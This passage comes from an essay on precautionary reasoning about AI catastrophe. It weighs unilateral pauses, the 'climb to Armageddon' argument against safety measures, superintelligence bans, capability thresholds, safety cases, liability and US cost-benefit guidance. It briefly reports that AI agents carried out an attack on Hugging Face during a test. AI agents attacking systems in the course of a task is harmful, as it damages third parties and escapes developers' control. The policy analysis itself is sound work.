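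Whether the condition is met therefore depends on the policy. People can accept testing and short delays without losing much that they care about. A permanent prohibition could deprive them of a great deal, so its supporters need some estimate of the risk to justify it.

### Precautions that could make things worse

Manson objected that a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. Some of the ways this could happen with AI are more than mere possibilities.

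Rivalry between states can make pausing AI development riskier than continuing it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe AI development as a race that no single player can stop, because everyone would have to agree to a ban and each has an interest in carrying on. Druzin and colleagues think Chinese models such as DeepSeek have made the competition fiercer. If a careful country stops alone, a less careful one may launch an advanced system first. Suppose launching a system now carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a pause would cut that to 3%, but a rival that launched during the pause would impose a risk of 15%. Pausing raises the overall risk if the rival has more than a one-in-six chance of launching during the pause.

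This is a good argument against pausing alone, but a weak one against pausing together. It is also easy to abuse, because each side can point to the other's progress as a reason to hurry. If both do so, both face more danger than if they had slowed down.

A ban that fails could also leave people less prepared. Grossi imagines an accident that leads governments to cut funding for AI research. In this scenario, someone builds powerful AI anyway, mainly by having AI improve itself, and the people who might have learned to control it have fallen behind. Grossi suggests nuclear power as a precedent, where funding dried up after disasters such as Chernobyl and countries kept using older, less safe reactors. Governments could reduce this danger by continuing to fund safety research during a ban, although some of that research requires studying powerful models.

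Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, make the more surprising argument that safety measures themselves may be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

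1. AI will at some point have a serious safety failure, which they define as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and his co-authors present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the very implausible conclusion that people shouldn't make AI safer. They consider several replies. Optimists say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, and others say that people can limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and his colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that protection has to be almost perfect when destruction needs no precision. Even if safety is usually ahead of danger, one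 lapse at the wrong time could be catastrophic.

The argument's main weakness is its focus on the first failure. A small disaster makes the world safer only if it prevents a larger one. Cappelen and his co-authors discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but it still saves 2,000 people if the other attacks will happen anyway. The argument against safety therefore holds only if people respond to a small disaster by stopping, or by learning something they wouldn't have learned otherwise.

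Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest that people who hope for a ban should use accidents to win support for one.

Events in 2026 give only modest support to that hope. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. A disaster that killed thousands might provoke a much stronger reaction, but it might also lead governments to put the technology under military control. Campaigners can also publicise near misses, in which no one dies. No one could justify deliberately leaving people unprotected without very strong evidence that only deaths will persuade them.

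### Regulating, prohibiting and slowing down

Tokson recommends maximin for AI and describes California's SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Strictly applied, maximin doesn't support such a law. Extinction remains possible even if developers meet basic safety requirements, so the worst case is unchanged and maximin would require a ban.

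Tokson also accepts that a regulation might be unjustified if the innovation it prevents would probably be worth more than the harm it avoids. That requires weighing outcomes, which maximin doesn't do. His proposal is easier to defend as a safeguard that sacrifices little and has a positive expected value across most of the plausible range. Supporters of regulation would still have to show that the risk is substantial, but they wouldn't have to calculate it precisely. Tokson thinks they can already show this because, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Grace and colleagues found several figures for the share of experts who do, and only the highest is a majority.

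Druzin and his co-authors think states already have a legal duty to act. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the human right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to avoid killing them. In their view, since experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI isn't zero, scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction, and the burden falls on governments that do nothing. Druzin and his co-authors note that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI don't directly address extinction.

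Lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. A non-zero risk is also too low a threshold for applying it, because almost any powerful technology would qualify. The precautionary argument for a duty to regulate advanced AI would be stronger if it relied on the many researchers who consider the risk substantial. Even then, the duty would leave largely open how strict regulation must be, so a government could claim to meet it by requiring companies to file reports.

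The strictest proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in October 2025. Its statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, compares this with the rules for new drugs, which require companies to show that a drug is safe before they sell it. The burden of proof falls entirely on those who want to build superintelligence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposed the ban in a debate with Tegmark. He argued that lawmakers would struggle to define superintelligence and might prohibit useful systems that aren't dangerous.

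Tegmark's comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks it outrageous to ask for proof of safety in advance. But drug companies can test a drug on animals and then on a few volunteers, whereas AI researchers can test weaker systems but may not know whether the results apply to a much stronger one. Requiring a consensus also gives great power to the most pessimistic experts, as maximin expected utility does when one of them sets the top of the range. The prohibition makes most sense as a way of waiting to learn more, so its value depends on whether the research that could end it goes ahead.

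Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a milder case in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match it.

Evaluators weaken a company's incentive to avoid investigating its own products, but they don't reverse the burden of proof, because the company can carry on unless they find a problem and someone has the power to act on it. The other two steps deal with rivalry. A company that knows its competitors are slowing down has less reason to fear being overtaken, so slowing down is less likely to increase the overall risk.

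### Thresholds and safety cases

Some policies, such as capability thresholds, combine precaution with a weighing of costs and benefits. A developer decides in advance that a model will need particular protections if tests show it can do something dangerous, such as carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer doesn't have to estimate the chance of extinction. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to cross its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, so crossing the threshold led to something like the middle option in the three-option example.

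A threshold also determines who bears the burden of proof. Anyone who wants restrictions on a system below the threshold has to justify them, but once a system crosses it, the developer has to show that its protections are good enough. This is a practical compromise, but the tests may miss an ability that people discover later. Thresholds also share the weakness of any rule that considers decisions one at a time.

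A safety case puts more of the burden on the developer. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring them before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. A rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out during a test.

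Deciding whether a system is "safe enough" can involve expected-value reasoning, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how good the evidence must be. Safety cases therefore require the developer to prove safety, as the strong precautionary principle does, but the level of safety required can be set by weighing costs and benefits. The risk of rare disasters is still hard to estimate, but the developer, who knows the most about the system, has to make the first attempt.

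Companies can abandon rules that they set for themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier calculation about rivals shows how this could be reasonable, since a pause by one careful company may just let a careless one go first. But companies are also most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so the new policy could let Anthropic continue without adequate safeguards when a pause might be needed most. A legal requirement that applied to every company would remove much of the excuse that rivals won't pause, though companies could still point to rivals in other countries.

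Governments also have to choose between acting before the harm and acting after it. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before releasing a model. Under a liability system, it can release the model without permission but must pay for any damage. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people who expect accidents to lead to a ban may have reason to prefer liability because it is less likely to prevent them. Under liability, victims usually have to prove what caused their injuries. Liability is also poor protection against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after human extinction no one would be alive to bring a claim.

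### American guidance on cost-benefit analysis

American agencies must generally compare the costs and benefits of important new rules, following guidance in a document called Circular A-4. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposes adding explicit guidance on catastrophic risks to the circular. He rejects the precautionary principle partly because he agrees with Friedman that every choice implies a view of the probabilities. He also finds maximin useless for daily work, because no measure against a pandemic eliminates the worst case, so officials can't use it to decide which measures to fund.

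Phillips-Robins doesn't want officials to rely only on numbers, though. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. By that estimate, any programme that cuts the risk by one in a million is worth $600 million, and almost anyone can claim to have such a programme. Phillips-Robins would therefore require agencies to support the calculation with a plausible argument in words. He would also tell them not to ignore a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

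The guidance has changed twice since he wrote. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version of the circular in November 2023, and President Trump ordered officials to bring it back in January 2025. CPAC, a conservative advocacy group, welcomed the end of the Biden version. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also restored the 1992 text of a separate circular on federal programmes. Agencies still have to do the analysis, and National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) treats Circular A-4 as a current requirement. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026) reported a proposal to exempt tax rules from the White House's requirement for cost-benefit analysis.

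The restored version is the one that Phillips-Robins wanted to amend, so the gap he identified has returned. It also gives less weight to the future, because it instructs agencies to discount later costs and benefits at 3% and 7% a year, while the Biden version used 2%. A catastrophe twenty years away counts for 67% of its full value at 2%, but 26% at 7%. However, the 2003 text lets agencies consider postponing a decision while they gather data, though it notes that delay has costs too.

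Cost-benefit analysis puts the burden on the agency to show that a rule is worth its cost. This is a serious obstacle for AI rules, because companies can say what a safety requirement would cost them, while the main benefit is a small reduction in an unknown probability. Officials may then leave the benefit out. When the Environmental Protection Agency repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants in 2026, it put a dollar value on the savings to industry but none on the harm to health, according to the National Law Review. An AI safety rule analysed this way would always fail.

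Officials could avoid this by calculating a break-even point. On Posner's figure, a rule that cost $6 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by at least one in 100,000. Officials would then have to argue only that the reduction was probably at least that large. They would still need evidence that the rule works, but they would not have to settle whether the chance of extinction is 0.4% or 10%.
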